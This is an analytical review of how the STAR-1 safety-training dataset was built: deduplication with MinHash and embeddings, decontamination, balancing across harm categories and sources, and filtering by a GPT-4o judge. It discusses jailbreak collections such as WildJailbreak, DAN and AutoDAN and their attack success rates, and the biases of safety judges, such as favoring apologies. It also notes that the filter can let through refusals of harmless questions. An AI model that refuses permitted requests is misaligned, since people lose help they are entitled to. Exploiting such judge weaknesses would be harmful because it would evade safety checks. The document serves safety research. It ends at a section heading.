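Redundant questions make a test look more precise than it is. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the number of independent questions, so Jin and colleagues calculate that intervals based on 200 questions are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. They expect no systematic shift in the average scores. Still, a model that refuses the question behind the group of 12 gets credit 12 times, so they also calculated some results with each group counted once.

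### MinHash

FUSE's 200 questions form 19,900 pairs, which a computer can check in moments. STAR-1's raw pool forms about 140 billion pairs. MinHash, a method from 1997, reduces the computation needed to compare that many by estimating Jaccard similarity from short signatures.

A program uses a hash function to turn each word in a prompt into an arbitrary-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the prompts' similarity.

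Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) then avoids comparing every signature with every other. It divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two prompts only if their signatures match in at least one whole band. For a pair with Jaccard similarity *J*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ. The diary request and the party question share 8 of the 12 words found in either, so *J* is 0.67. With 20 bands of five numbers, the program has a 94% chance of comparing them. The diary request and its paraphrase share 4 of 17 words, so their chance is 1.4%.

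In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged seven prompt collections, including BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildChat, to test the safety of 15 reasoning models. They used MinHash with LSH, measuring overlap in tokens, to remove repeated prompts and lightly modified attack templates, which could otherwise give one dataset or style of jailbreak too much weight. They don't state how much overlap made two prompts duplicates.

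Li and colleagues had about 43,000 prompts left after filtering and deduplication, close to STAR-1's 41,000, but the two pools probably contain different kinds of repetition. MinHash compares words, so Li and colleagues' pool may still have many paraphrases of the same request. Wang and colleagues' embedding test would have removed many of them. But MinHash on whole prompts is less likely than a 5-gram test to treat two long, unrelated requests as duplicates because they begin in the same way.

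### Decontamination and its limit

Decontamination uses the same duplicate checks to compare training prompts with test prompts. If a model has trained on a test question, a safe answer may only show that it remembers the question. Wang and colleagues removed any training prompt that matched a test prompt under the settings in the right-hand column of the settings table. They used a sequence length of eight words for every source, regardless of how strictly they had filtered duplicates within that source.

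These tests compare individual prompts, so they can't remove overlap that comes from producing training and test prompts the same way. WildJailbreak supplied about half of STAR-1's raw pool and also 250 of its 1,033 safety test prompts. In both sets, language models disguised harmful requests with tactics taken from the same chat logs. A disguised request about fraud in the training data and one about weapons in the test can differ enough to pass every check, even if the same model wrote both with the same tactics. This shared method makes it hard to defend Wang and colleagues' description of WildJailbreak, along with WildChat, as having "harder OOD scenarios", where OOD (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data.

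*WildTeaming at Scale* shows how much it can matter when training and test prompts are made by the same method. The team created a separate WildJailbreak test set the same way as the training data and called it "in-domain". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions, with or without safety data, and measured how often attacks succeeded on this test set and on others, including DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of jailbreak templates written by people.

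| Safety data added | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks only | 1.0% | 44.3% |
| Older public safety data, including DAN | 67.7% | 27.3% |
| All four parts of WildJailbreak | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks almost eliminated successful attacks of the same kind but left two-thirds of the successful DAN attacks. The older data, which included DAN prompts, helped against DAN but hardly at all against WildJailbreak. A high score on a test that resembles the training data can therefore greatly overstate a model's resistance to other attacks. The last row is an exception, because the full WildJailbreak dataset, which includes direct and harmless prompts, protected better against DAN than the data that contained DAN prompts.

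The safety rate on WildJailbreak rose by an average of 35.4 percentage points across the five models that Wang and colleagues trained on STAR-1. That figure doesn't measure how much of the gain would carry over to jailbreaks made in another way. STAR-1 is far smaller than the sets in the Llama 2 experiment, so it gave the models fewer examples from which to learn the patterns of one method. The models also gained 21.4 points on WildChat, which contains prompts from real users and is not one of STAR-1's sources.

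WildChat is not completely independent of the training data either. Of the 105,438 tactics behind WildJailbreak, 62,218 came from WildChat conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. Wang and colleagues used the same tool's scores to pick their WildChat test prompts. So some tactics in the training data may have come from the test prompts themselves, and comparing their wording probably wouldn't reveal it.

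Holding out whole collections separates the prompts more cleanly. Li and colleagues used AdvBench, SaladBench, SimpleSafetyTests and WildJailbreak only for a separate test. Their main pool includes WildChat, so the link through the chat logs remains, but no WildJailbreak prompt appears in both the pool and the test. Wang and colleagues could have done the same by giving up half of their raw records, or by testing on someone else's jailbreaks.

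### How strict the threshold should be

The choice of threshold is supported more by argument than by evidence. Wang and colleagues compared different traces and judge scores, but they didn't train models on pools deduplicated at different thresholds.

The argument for a strict threshold is that a loose one lets a single template dominate. UltraSafety's borrowed requests were expanded with AutoDAN, an automated attack that alters jailbreaks written by people. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured the average embedding similarity between AutoDAN's successful attacks on a range of harmful requests at 0.95 to 0.97, depending on the model under attack, compared with about 0.53 for WildTeaming's own attacks. If many AutoDAN prompts stayed in a pool, a large share of the training examples could begin in almost the same way, and a model might learn to refuse any prompt with that opening.

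The same figures show a risk in removing such prompts automatically. AutoDAN's attacks carried different harmful requests, yet their embeddings were nearly the same, presumably because the long text around each request affected the embedding more than the request did. A strict test would keep one attack and delete the others, including any whose request appeared nowhere else in the pool.

The argument for a loose threshold is that a strict one deletes useful rewordings. A pool might contain the diary request in five forms: blunt, polite, joking, set in a story and accompanied by an excuse. If all five lead to a refusal, the training data shows the model that rewording the request doesn't change the answer. A strict embedding test would leave only one form, and the model would have to generalize from it to the other four.

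The Llama 2 experiment somewhat supports this argument. Training on WildJailbreak's direct harmful requests alone reduced the success rate of HarmBench's direct requests from 59.1% to 5.0%, but WildJailbreak's disguised requests still succeeded 58.2% of the time. After training on the disguised requests alone, WildJailbreak's disguised requests succeeded only 1.0% of the time, but HarmBench's direct requests still succeeded 32.1% of the time. Training on both kinds brought the rates down to 5.7% for HarmBench and 0.2% for WildJailbreak. The team sampled 50,000 of the 50,050 direct requests, so the combined set would have included the direct original of nearly every disguised request. The experiment can't show whether that pairing helped or whether any mixture of direct and disguised requests would have worked as well.

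Each rewording also takes up a larger share of a small dataset. The Llama 2 team had room for tens of thousands of prompts of each kind. In a set of 1,000 prompts, five wordings of every request would leave room for only 200 different requests, and the set might miss some kinds of harm.

A developer could reduce the conflict by adjusting each test separately. Limiting the number of prompts that share a long word sequence would keep any one template from dominating the pool, and raising the embedding similarity threshold would keep more paraphrases. STAR-1's tests allowed few templated prompts or paraphrases, because a prompt had to differ from the rest in word sequence, vocabulary and meaning to stay in the pool.

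## Balancing harm categories and sources

After deduplication and a judge model's quality check, Wang and colleagues had 2,368 prompts left and wanted 1,000. They removed prompts one at a time from the largest harm categories and source collections, rather than sampling at random, so that a few common kinds of request would not fill most of the small dataset.

### Why pools are lopsided

Merging prompt collections produces a pool whose overall mix nobody planned, because each collection's builder chose its topics and size for a separate purpose. As a result, two of STAR-1's 18 sources dominated its raw pool.

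Harmful requests from real users are also spread unevenly across categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, took 60 of its 200 harmful prompts from a large collection of real chatbot conversations to preserve patterns of natural use. Hateful and sexual requests dominated the harmful part of that collection, so the study capped the number of prompts per category. Even with the caps, 44 of the 60 prompts fell into three of the study's 14 categories: hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation.

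Some of the imbalance comes from how people define the categories. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) puts 67.13% of its safety-related prompts in one category, "Illicit", which covers everything from general wrongdoing to biological weapons. Splitting that category in two would make the same prompts look more balanced.

Balance across categories matters for STAR-1 because each category has its own policy, which the target model can learn only from the traces. Under the self-harm policy, for example, the model should respond with compassion and suggest contacting a helpline, while most other policies mainly call for refusal. If only ten of the thousand prompts concerned self-harm, the dataset would contain only ten examples of that policy being applied.

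Balancing sources is meant to vary the prompts' wording. Wang and colleagues wanted some prompts written by people, some generated by models and some filled in from templates. They cite earlier research in which more diverse training data helped models handle unfamiliar tasks.

Giving each harm category an equal share is also a choice. A perfectly balanced set would have as many prompts about copyright as about violence, regardless of how often people ask about each or how much harm an answer could do.

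### Assigning prompts to categories

GPT-4o receives each prompt with the definitions of STAR-1's eight categories and returns a list of all that apply:

- harassment, hate and discrimination
- sexual and adult content
- violence and physical harm
- self-harm
- illicit and criminal behaviour
- misinformation and disinformation
- privacy and personal data
- intellectual property

The definitions of the harm categories overlap. Threats appear under both harassment and violence, and terrorism comes under violence while its financing comes under crime. Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details. The example has a privacy label, but it is also fraud, which the definition of criminal behaviour explicitly includes.

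Counting is more complicated when prompts can have more than one label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts in eight categories, and 300 of the prompts have two labels while the rest have one. The 1,300 labels make the category shares add up to 130%, so the average share is 16.25% instead of 12.5%. A category with 140 prompts (14%) would be above average if the average is fixed at one-eighth, but below average if it is calculated from the labels.

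A prompt with two labels has two category shares, and Wang and colleagues don't explain which one they use. They describe GPT-4o's output as 41,000 prompt-category pairs, about one per prompt, so they may have counted each prompt only once.

The category labels are also uncertain. In *SafeRBench*, a safety test for reasoning models, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and human annotators chose the same category for a harmful query 84.57% of the time. Their six categories differ from STAR-1's, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to STAR-1. Still, with that much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two categories may mean little.

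### The discard rule

Wang and colleagues give every remaining prompt *x* a score. If *N* prompts remain, *N*ₛ of them from the same source as *x* and *N*꜀ in the same category, the two shares are

*p*ₛ(*x*) = *N*ₛ / *N* and *p*꜀(*x*) = *N*꜀ / *N*

and the score is

*P*(*x*) = *p*ₛ(*x*) × *p*꜀(*x*) if both shares are at or above their averages, and 0 otherwise.

A program removes the prompt with the highest score, recalculates the shares, and repeats this until 1,000 prompts remain. Wang and colleagues call the score a discard probability, but the program doesn't sample prompts at random. It always removes the one with the highest score, even if that score is only 0.05.

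They don't spell out what the averages are. The simplest reading is 1/18 (5.6%) for sources and 1/8 (12.5%) for categories, which assumes that every source still has prompts and that each prompt counts in one category. The scores then work out as follows:

| Source's share | Category's share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.12 |
| 40% | 13% | 0.052 |
| 40% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 30% | 0 |

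The first prompt would be removed before the others. The third comes from the same dominant source but is safe from removal because its category is small. The score also drops abruptly at the average category share, so a prompt in a category with a 13% share scores 0.052, while one in a category with a 12% share scores zero.

The choice of label can therefore determine whether a prompt is selected. If the request for a deceptive email came from the 40% source, and crime had a 30% share and privacy 10%, the request would score 0.12 as a crime prompt and zero as a privacy prompt.

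Each removal changes the scores very little. In a pool of 2,368 prompts, a source that supplies 40% of the pool has about 947 prompts, and a category that covers 30% has about 710. Removing one prompt that belongs to both lowers the score of the remaining prompts in that combination from 0.1199 to 0.1197. If no other combination of source and category has a similar score, the program will keep removing prompts from this one for some time.

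Small groups keep all their prompts as long as some prompt still has a positive score. At the last removal, when 1,001 prompts remain, the average is 55.6 prompts per source and 125.1 per category. Any source that began with 55 or fewer of the 2,368 prompts therefore keeps them all, as does any category that began with 125 or fewer.

### Ties and dead ends

Sometimes the formula gives no guidance at all. Take ten prompts from three sources (A, B and C) in three categories (X, Y and Z):

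| Source | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The average share is one-third for both sources and categories. Only source A and category X are above it, and A has no prompts in X. Every prompt therefore scores zero, so the rule doesn't determine which one to remove.

Removing one of A's prompts in Y, one of A's in Z, one of B's in X and one of C's in X would leave a perfectly balanced set of six, with two prompts from each source and two in each category. But the scores wouldn't lead to any of these removals, because whichever came first would improve only the balance of sources or only the balance of categories.

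STAR-1 probably avoided this problem for most of the process, because its largest sources likely have many prompts in its largest categories. Wang and colleagues don't say whether all the scores ever reached zero.

Ties are much more common than dead ends. All prompts with the same source and category have the same score, because the rule doesn't use the content of the prompts. For example, if a source's crime category has 199 prompts about credit card fraud and one about organ trafficking, all 200 have the same score, even though losing the organ trafficking prompt would remove a whole topic. Quality scores can't break the tie, because the judge gave every prompt at this stage a perfect score. Wang and colleagues don't describe a tie-break, so the order of the file may have decided many of the 1,368 removals.

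### How balanced STAR-1 became

Wang and colleagues chart the category and source shares of the 41,000 deduplicated prompts next to those of the final 1,000. They describe the final set as "significantly more balanced", although still uneven. The source chart groups ten small collections under "Others". These had about 3,400 records before deduplication, so they made up at most 8.3% of the 41,000.

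The charts don't show how much of the change came from the discard rule, because the judge also filtered traces between the two sets they compare. If the judge rejected most traces in a large category, that alone would have made the pool more even. If it rejected the largest share of traces in a small category, the discard rule would have started with a less even pool than the charts suggest.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining unevenness to prioritizing quality. They chose only among prompts with perfect scores, and some categories and sources had few, either because they started small or because their traces were worse. They thought it infeasible to bring these up to the size of the larger categories without accepting lower scores.

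A shortage of good prompts is a good reason for a category to be too small, but the rule can also leave a category too large for reasons unrelated to any shortage. If a large category consists mostly of prompts from below-average sources, those prompts all score zero, and the program removes prompts from other categories first.

### Quotas, risk levels and caps

Gao and colleagues balanced their dataset by harm category and severity instead of source. They started with 24,750 harmful queries from public collections. GPT-3.5 assigned each query one of six categories and a low, medium or high risk level. People then filtered the queries, removed duplicates and checked random samples of the labels. The final 1,128 queries are split evenly on both measures, or about 188 per category and 376 per risk level.

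A query is low level if it concerns an individual and has no actionable detail. It is medium if the harm targets a group, and high if the query promotes systemic harm or calls for spreading it widely. The labelling instructions allow only one category per query, even when several apply, so the counts don't have STAR-1's problem with multiple labels. This rule leads to some odd placements, such as incitement to suicide under "Ethics & Legal Evasion".

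STAR-1 does not control for severity, so its thousand prompts could be well balanced by category and still consist almost entirely of extreme requests, or of mild ones. SafeRBench balances severity, but it is an evaluation set, and having enough queries at each level lets Gao and colleagues compare how models respond to mild and severe requests. Their results can't show whether a training set needs the same spread.

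*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark for filters that detect harmful prompts and responses, fixed the size of each category in advance. It has 100 prompts for each of 11 harm categories, plus 300 harmless prompts. For each harm category, the plan was to write 30 prompts by hand, take 40 from existing datasets and generate 30 with a language model that has few safety restrictions. This split limits the influence of any one author or source.

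Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, narrowed the generated prompts in each category to the best 40, and people chose 30 of those. Another model then paraphrased the chosen prompts to hide the first model's style. Two of the three authors approved every prompt in the set.

Quotas solve the shortage that Wang and colleagues describe, because a builder who runs short in a category can make more prompts. Waibl and colleagues had to generate extra prompts for two categories. They found too few existing prompts about harm to minors, which they wouldn't write by hand for ethical reasons, and too few about cheating, plagiarism and spam. They generated 380 prompts in total, so these two categories must have needed 110 between them instead of the planned 60. Each category has its 100 prompts, but the mix of sources varies.

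This approach takes more human work than applying a formula. It also suits a test set better than it would suit STAR-1, because a new prompt could fill a gap in STAR-1 only if its trace and answer received perfect scores.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* has 10 prompts in each of 14 harm categories, 140 in total, plus 60 from real conversations. The 60 vary naturally in category, so each category ends up with between 10 and 25 prompts. Even the rarest category has some coverage, and the common ones still have more.

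Large training sets don't need to be balanced as strictly as small ones. *DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to classify content as safe or unsafe, reduced 1,121,574 samples to 811,897. The sampling limits the most common of nine risk types and keeps rare ones, including politically sensitive content, which STAR-1 leaves out. It also sets target shares for safe, unsafe and borderline samples, and the 44,763 borderline samples make up 5.5% of the final set. A rare category with a 1% share would still have about 8,100 examples in a set this size, but only ten in a set of 1,000.

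### Does balancing make a model safer?

STAR-1's published experiments don't isolate the effect of balancing. In both the original paper and the version for the AI conference AAAI 2026, Wang and colleagues vary the judge scores, remove the reasoning traces and add harmless prompts, but they never compare their 1,000 balanced prompts with 1,000 chosen at random from the same 2,368. The comparison by judge score might partly reflect balancing, because they balanced the high-scoring set and don't say whether they balanced the lower-scoring one. A direct test would be quick because it would need training on so few prompts.

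The closest available evidence is from Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 general instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, all from one pool of 2,483. In one condition they drew the safety examples at random, and in another equally from each harm category. They scored the model's responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

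| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced | Successful attacks, random | Successful attacks, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

The last two columns come from a separate test on SaladBench's disguised prompts.

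In Pham and colleagues' experiments, balanced sampling across harm categories usually did slightly better than random sampling, but the confidence intervals overlap at every dataset size. The advantage disappears on the harm score at 500 examples and reverses on the attack test at 350. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that diversity across categories is crucial. The number of examples mattered far more. Going from 150 random examples to 250 lowered the harm score by 0.53, while balancing the 150 lowered it by 0.16.

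Balancing may have had little room to help at the largest size, because a random 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483 would share about 400, on average, with any other 1,000. The pool was also fairly uniform, since all its prompts came from Anthropic's red-team data, and balancing might help more with a less uniform pool. An average score can also hide a large improvement in a rare category.

The choice of prompts within a category also seems to matter, at least in very small sets. Pham and colleagues tried picking the examples closest to each category's average embedding, which favors typical requests. With 100 examples, this gave a harm score of 1.52, compared with 1.82 for random picks within each category. With 1,000 examples, it did slightly worse than random picks, at 0.60 compared with 0.53. They report only one result for typical examples at each size, so these differences are less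 certain than the averages for random picks. STAR-1's rule does not specify how to make this choice when prompts tie.

The experiment also differs from STAR-1 in using an ordinary chat model, Llama 2, and in mixing 20,000 harmless instructions with safety examples that had no reasoning traces. Pham and colleagues balanced only categories, so they didn't test the other half of the discard rule, which is meant to balance sources.

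## Selecting by a judge model's scores

The prompts that reached the balancing stage had already passed GPT-4o's quality check, which scored the teacher's trace and answer for each prompt, not the prompt itself.

### The scoring rubric

For each record, GPT-4o reads the prompt, the trace, the answer and the policies for the prompt's category, then gives three scores from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues describe what each level means, and the table paraphrases their descriptions of the top and middle of each scale.

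| Criterion | 10 | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compliance | Nothing harmful, misleading or unethical | Slight harm, mostly offset by the rest | Moderate harm that needs correcting |
| Relevant rules only | Applies only the rules that fit the request, and uses what they say | Several unnecessary rules, with little of their content | Wrong rules or missing ones; policies named but not explained |
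| Sound reasoning | Fully logical, and consistent with the answer | Some inconsistent or unclear steps | Major flaws that affect accuracy |

Wang and colleagues kept only the records that scored 10 on all three scales, which left 2,368 of 40,961, or 5.8%. This rule excludes records with even minor flaws, since slightly risky wording lowers the safety score to 8 or 9, and one or two mentions of an unnecessary rule lower the relevance score to 8. In their example of the process, a refusal to write a deceptive email scores 9, 7 and 8, so it would have been excluded.

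The rubric has no scale for how realistic, unusual or difficult a prompt is. A vague prompt can be kept, or an important one dropped, depending on how well the teacher wrote a single trace. Unnecessary refusals can also pass. The safety criterion mentions helpfulness, but its levels describe only degrees of risk and harm, so a polite refusal of a harmless question could still score 10 for safety.

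### High scores against middling scores

To test the filter, Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with a second set of 1,000 records, which came from the same pool of 41,000 but had an average score of 7.7. They trained two distilled Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on each set. The table gives the safety rates in percent.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Average score 7.7 | Perfect scores |
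|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | StrongREJECT | 18.2 | 72.8 | 93.3 |
| 1.5B | JailbreakBench | 19.0 | 81.0 | 96.0 |
| 1.5B | WildChat | 52.7 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| 1.5B | WildJailbreak | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| 1.5B | Average | 35.8 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| 7B | StrongREJECT | 36.1 | 93.3 | 99.0 |
| 7B | JailbreakBench | 37.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| 7B | WildChat | 58.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 50.0 | 74.0 | 87.6 |
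| 7B | Average | 45.4 | 83.9 | 93.3 |

Models trained on the perfect-score set had higher safety rates on every test, by an average of 14.3 points for the smaller model and 9.4 for the larger. Chance in which prompts the tests included could explain only about three points either way. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Wang and colleagues report only one result for each model and training set. Average scores on general reasoning tests differed little between the two sets, by less than 1.5 points.

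Records with middling scores gave the smaller model about three-quarters of the improvement that those with perfect scores did, and the larger model about four-fifths.

The comparison doesn't show which flaws in the middling set mattered. A record can average 7.7 because it is a harmless refusal that barely mentions the policy (10, 3 and 10) or because it has slight faults on all three scales (8, 8 and 7). Some of the answers may have been unsafe, and training on those would teach a model to comply with harmful requests. If unsafe answers explain the gap, a simple safe-or-unsafe check would have worked as well as the three scales.

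The prompts in the two sets may also differ in their mix of harm categories, sources, difficulty and disguised requests. A cleaner test would use the same thousand prompts twice, once with perfect traces and once with middling ones.

### The missing controls

Neither the original paper nor the AAAI version includes a model trained on a random thousand of the 41,000 records, or on all of them. The experiment therefore shows that training on records with perfect scores works better than training on records with middling scores, but not that filtering works better than not filtering. Wang and colleagues don't report the pool's average score. If most rejected records were only a point or two short of perfect, a random thousand would average well above 7.7 and might come close to STAR-1.

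Wang and colleagues did not train on all 41,000 records, which would have shown whether the filter improves on simply using more data. They base their claim that it does on a comparison with SafeChain's 40,000 records, which have different prompts and traces. The full run would have been practical because the teacher had already written the traces, and training an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken about 31 hours on the same hardware, at 45 minutes per thousand records.

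Studies of other kinds of training data do include such controls, with mixed results. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares s1K, a set of 1,000 problems for teaching general reasoning, with 1,000 random problems and with the full set of 59,000 from which s1K was selected. The random set performed poorly, and the paper attributes s1K's success to selecting for quality, difficulty and diversity together.

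Selecting traces by a judge's scores made almost no difference in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026). A model trained on the 15,607 best-structured traces out of 62,562 averaged 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random 15,607 and 69.5 for the full set. The preregistered prediction was a gain of more than two points. The judge's scores measured only how well structured a trace was, so a filter that also catches wrong or unsafe answers might do better.

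*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to STAR-1's judging stage. Judge models scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 general prompts. The team kept the best answer to each prompt, then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each selection. Four other models then judged the results.

When 50% of the answers were kept, those selected on a five-point scale beat randomly selected ones under all four evaluation judges, by about 5 to 11 wins per hundred test prompts. When 10% were kept, no scoring format beat random selection under more than two of the four judges. The 10% result is more relevant to STAR-1, whose filter kept 5.8%, but these results come from general instructions, and the judges rated helpfulness and correctness rather than safety.

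For safety data, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 5,616 examples selected with Llama Guard gave results similar to training on the full set of about 40,000, and that selecting by the model's internal signals did better. Its baselines were the full set, keyword matching and Llama Guard, but not a random sample of 5,616, which might also have matched the full set.

### A tilt towards obvious harm

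A filter on traces is also a filter on prompts, and it may favor some kinds of harm over others. The argument has three premises:

1. Clear-cut requests tend to get cleaner traces. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the teacher can cite one rule and refuse. With a borderline request, it has to weigh rules against each other, guess at the user's purpose and perhaps write a partial answer.
2. Cleaner traces tend to score higher. An extra rule, an unclear step or a riskily worded partial answer each costs points.
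3. A record survives only if it loses no points, and the teacher wrote just one trace per prompt.

If all three hold, the surviving prompts lean more towards obvious harm than the pool did.

A small difference in pass rates could substantially reduce the share of hard-to-judge prompts. Suppose these prompts make up 30% of the pool, and 3% of their traces get perfect scores, compared with 7% for clear-cut prompts. The filter would keep 5.8% of the pool, as GPT-4o did, but the share of hard-to-judge prompts would fall from 30% to about 16%. These pass rates are invented, as nobody has published the real ones.

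The second premise follows almost directly from the rubric, and the third describes the procedure. The first is the weakest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. The team had GPT-4o mini answer requests about violence and other overt harms, and requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance. The overt requests mostly drew refusals or standard disclaimers, with so little variety that the team didn't paraphrase them for a later test. The model refused almost none of the other requests, and its answers to them varied much more. Uniform answers should be easier to write without faults, but the team didn't score reasoning traces.

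Traces for obviously harmful requests can also score poorly. For example, a request to track down and threaten a witness plainly breaks several policies, but if GPT-4o has assigned it only to harassment, a trace that also cites the privacy rules could lose points for relevance. The filter may therefore favor requests that can be refused under a single rule, which are often, but not always, the obviously harmful ones.

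*SafeChain* (2025) uses a similar filter that depends even more directly on difficulty. It had a distilled 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts five times, and kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five answers safe. About 40,000 prompts passed. The prompts that were hardest for the DeepSeek model to answer safely were the most likely to be removed. If the answers are independent, a prompt that draws an unsafe answer 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing, and one that draws an unsafe answer 20% of the time has a 33% chance.

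The tilt is untested for STAR-1. The shortage of perfect scores in some categories suggests that scores varied with the kind of prompt, but Wang and colleagues don't compare how obvious the harm was in prompts that passed and failed. Anyone could check with the 41,000 records they released, by having people who can't see the scores rate how obvious the harm is in a few hundred prompts that passed and a few hundred that failed.

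The safety results are inconclusive. A set of obvious requests should help most with direct questions, such as those in StrongREJECT. The perfect-score set's biggest advantage over the middling set was on StrongREJECT for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on WildJailbreak and WildChat for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, the larger model had little room to improve on StrongREJECT because it already scored above 90% there after training on the middling set.

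### How reliable the judge is

Wang and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o's scores, so evidence on the model's reliability as a judge has to come from other data. Most of that evidence concerns the simpler task of deciding whether a response is safe.

*IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o's safety labels with those of human annotators on 3,000 responses in English and South Asian languages. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.64 across harm categories. It rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge model and human annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 in three Indian languages when they labelled responses as safe or unsafe. They agreed less on graded scores.

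Graded scores can agree well with human ratings, though. Li and colleagues had two judge models and three people rate the severity of harm in 80 samples from 1 to 5. A judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time for reasoning traces and 86.7% for final answers, and agreed at least as often as two people did.

Agreement between judge models and people also depends on the criterion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines how models respond to users with delusions or in distress, measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa. Three judge models agreed well with people on safety (0.74 to 0.86) but much less on empathy (0.17 to 0.57). This matters for STAR-1's self-harm records because GPT-4o had to judge whether they applied a policy that asks for compassion.

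A modern judge is fairly good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. But STAR-1's filter depends on telling a 10 from a 9, and two of its three scales rate how well a trace uses rules and reasons from them. The agreement figures don't measure how well a judge does either of these things.

#### Apologies and favorite numbers

Judges also react to features unrelated to safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of responses to safety-related prompts and asked 11 judge models whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, since an apology doesn't make harmful text safer. GPT-4o favored the apologetic version by a net 83 percentage points. When the two responses came from different models and so differed in substance, the apology shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 13 points.

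STAR-1's refusals often begin with "I'm sorry", so this preference could help them reach a perfect score. That would tilt the selection further towards obviously harmful requests, which are the most likely to get a flat refusal. The strength of this effect is unclear because GPT-4o scored STAR-1's records one at a time, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked it to compare pairs.

Judge models favor some scores over others, regardless of the text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) proposes a correction for this bias. In Gondara and colleagues' data, between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores on a 0–100 scale were multiples of five, depending on the judge, and the scale was equivalent to only about 7 to 12 equally used levels. Such a bias has little effect on an average but a large effect on a filter with a cut-off at one number. If GPT-4o tends to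 give very good work a 9, STAR-1's filter rejected many good traces for no reason, and if it tends to give a 10, the filter was less strict than it looks.

#### The wording of the policy

GPT-4o scores a trace against a written policy, so the wording of that policy could affect which records pass. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning, for example by moving exceptions to the front, and had three people certify each rewrite as equivalent. Four small judge models then judged AI agents' actions under both versions. Beyond the judges' normal variation between runs, the rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, and 18% to 43% of the flips were on cases that human annotators considered clear.

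Making a policy stricter or more lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, so the judges' verdicts did depend on what the policies said. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning caused no excess flips in a much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although 31% of the flips that did occur were unreasonable.

Wang and colleagues used one wording for each of their eight policies. Rewording the policies without changing their meaning would probably have changed some of the 2,368 selected records, even with the same traces.

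#### One model as classifier and scorer

The category that GPT-4o chose for a prompt determined both the policies the teacher saw and those used for scoring. A wrong label therefore spoils the trace and hides the mistake from the scorer. For example, the request for a deceptive email was labeled as privacy. The teacher's trace can score 10 for relevance if it keeps strictly to the privacy policy, but may lose points if it mentions, unprompted, that the request breaks the rules on crime.

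Using a second model as scorer would not fix this if it received the same label. It would have to choose the policies itself or see all eight. The arrangement does avoid another common problem, a judge favoring its own writing, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces.

Judges are also less consistent when requests are less obviously harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked whether each of six judges gave the same safety verdict when a request and response appeared in different languages. For Gemma 3, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 on overt harms and 0.29 on regulated advice and automated decisions. For Llama 3.3, the values were 0.79 and 0.51. The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses in the advice group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. A team's choice of judge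 could therefore heavily affect whether a borderline record passes a strict filter.

### Does a large pool make up for a noisy judge?

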